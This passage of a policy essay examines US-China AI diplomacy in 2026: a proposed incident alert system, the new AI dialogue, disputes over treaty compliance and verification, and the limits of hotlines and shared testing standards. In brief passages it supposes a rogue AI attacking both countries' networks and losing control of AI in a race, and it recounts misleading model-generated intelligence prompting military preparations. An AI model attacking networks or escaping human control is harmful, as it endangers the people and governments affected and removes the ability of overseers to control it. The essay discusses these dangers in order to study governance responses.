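Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents when he met Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Trump and Xi approved the system in Washington a few days later and established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House calls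 the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI, while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference is harmless in a press release, but for a treaty that limited "superintelligence", both countries would have to agree on what the word means.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. The next exchange of the AI dialogue was due in November, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

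The American government is willing to cooperate on particular dangers but not to slow down. Bessent wants to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he also told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he also opposed global regulation of AI.

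China's stated position is more favourable to international rules. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Beijing proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Analysts told Reuters that Beijing's priorities for the talks included how Washington would control the release of advanced models and whether it would restrict Chinese models that anyone can download.

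These positions resemble those in the "Optimal China" game, in which the country that was behind asked for cooperation and the country that was ahead saw little reason to agree. But Xi called for coordination rather than a pause, and his government might resist inspections as strongly as Trump resists regulation.

### Whether China would comply

Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They write that American companies would more or less obey a treaty because US courts would enforce it, while in China, where politics comes before law, the Communist Party would make sure that companies did not. They also argue that because China is behind in advanced models and chips, it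 would gain if other countries slowed down while it sped up in secret. As a precedent, they cite the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping arms control treaties.

This objection is serious for an agreement that relies on each country to police its own companies, as the Singapore Agreement did, but much weaker for one designed on the assumption that both sides will cheat whenever it benefits them. Inspectors don't need to trust China, and the threshold of trust calculated earlier depends on what they could find. If China refused to admit them, the United States could refuse to sign and would have lost only some time.

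China has its own reasons to doubt that the United States would keep an agreement. American courts might make companies obey a treaty, but they can't stop a president from withdrawing from it. The United States also has far more computing power than China, which it could use to race ahead after withdrawing.

Dodge and Hochberg also think that arms control is the wrong tool for AI. Traditional treaties count weapons and cap their number. A missile sits in a silo, and it takes years to build another. AI is a general-purpose technology, and the same model could draft a legal document and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. A thief can copy a model in hours. They believe that none of the resources that matter for AI, which are computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, can be inspected or capped. They say that Claude largely wrote this part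 of their article.

A treaty banning harmful uses of AI would be very hard to verify, because no inspector could tell from a data centre's power supply whether a finished model was writing contracts or malware. A limit on training avoids much of this problem because it applies before the model exists. Training takes computing time, which depends on chips and electricity that inspectors can at least partly measure. Weights and engineers are much harder to track, so an agreement would have to take effect before a dangerous model had weights to steal.

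As an alternative to an agreement, Dodge and Hochberg recommend that the United States deny China chips, cloud access, software and expertise while developing its own AI as fast as possible. But they point out that current controls leak badly, and stricter controls would require tracking many of the same chips that an agreement would. Export controls have the important advantage that Washington can impose them without China's consent. However, they don't reveal what is happening inside a Chinese data centre, and they do nothing about the danger from an American system.

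Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control of key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. They conclude that the West should use that control against China now, but the estimates also support negotiating now, because chips will be harder to count once China makes most of its own. Which conclusion is better depends mainly on how likely the United States is to lose control of its own AI in a race.

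### What non-binding steps can do

A hotline could prevent a mistake from becoming a war. If an AI attacked both countries' networks, each government could quickly tell the other that it was not responsible, though the other might not believe it. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a hotline for this purpose. Trump and Xi have approved a channel, but public statements don't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A hotline also fails if one side doesn't answer. China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

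Honest warnings about accidents could build some trust. Suppose a government that intends to keep an agreement reports 80 per cent of its serious accidents, and one that intends to cheat reports only 40 per cent. If a rival starts out 50 per cent sure of the government's good faith and then sees it report three accidents out of three, its confidence should rise to 89 per cent. But this calculation ignores a patient cheater, who would report every small accident and conceal the one that mattered. A hotline also would not reveal a project that the other side wants to hide.

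Agreeing to keep humans involved in military decisions is sensible, but it doesn't address a danger that had already appeared. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), which retells the story from a CNN report, shows that misleading AI output can lead to military preparations. Despite its title, it doesn't establish that an interception would have led to war, or that any AI made a military decision. Humans were involved throughout, so the rule that Bessent described would not have prevented the episode, but a requirement to check AI-generated intelligence against other sources might have.

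Shared standards for testing models are useful even without enforcement when the two countries' interests coincide. Neither wants criminals to use its models to attack power stations or make biological weapons, and a country that learns how to test for these abilities loses little by telling the other. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. Common tests would also give negotiators shared terms for a later treaty, including the thresholds at which its limits would apply.

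But standards can't hold back a government that thinks it is about to win. A shared test would only measure how dangerous its system is, and the government may already have decided to take the risk.

The talks can still be worthwhile. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Unofficial contacts help too. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who has taken part in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security for seven years. People who already know each other could draft inspection rules much faster than strangers, which would matter if an accident suddenly made both governments willing to sign.
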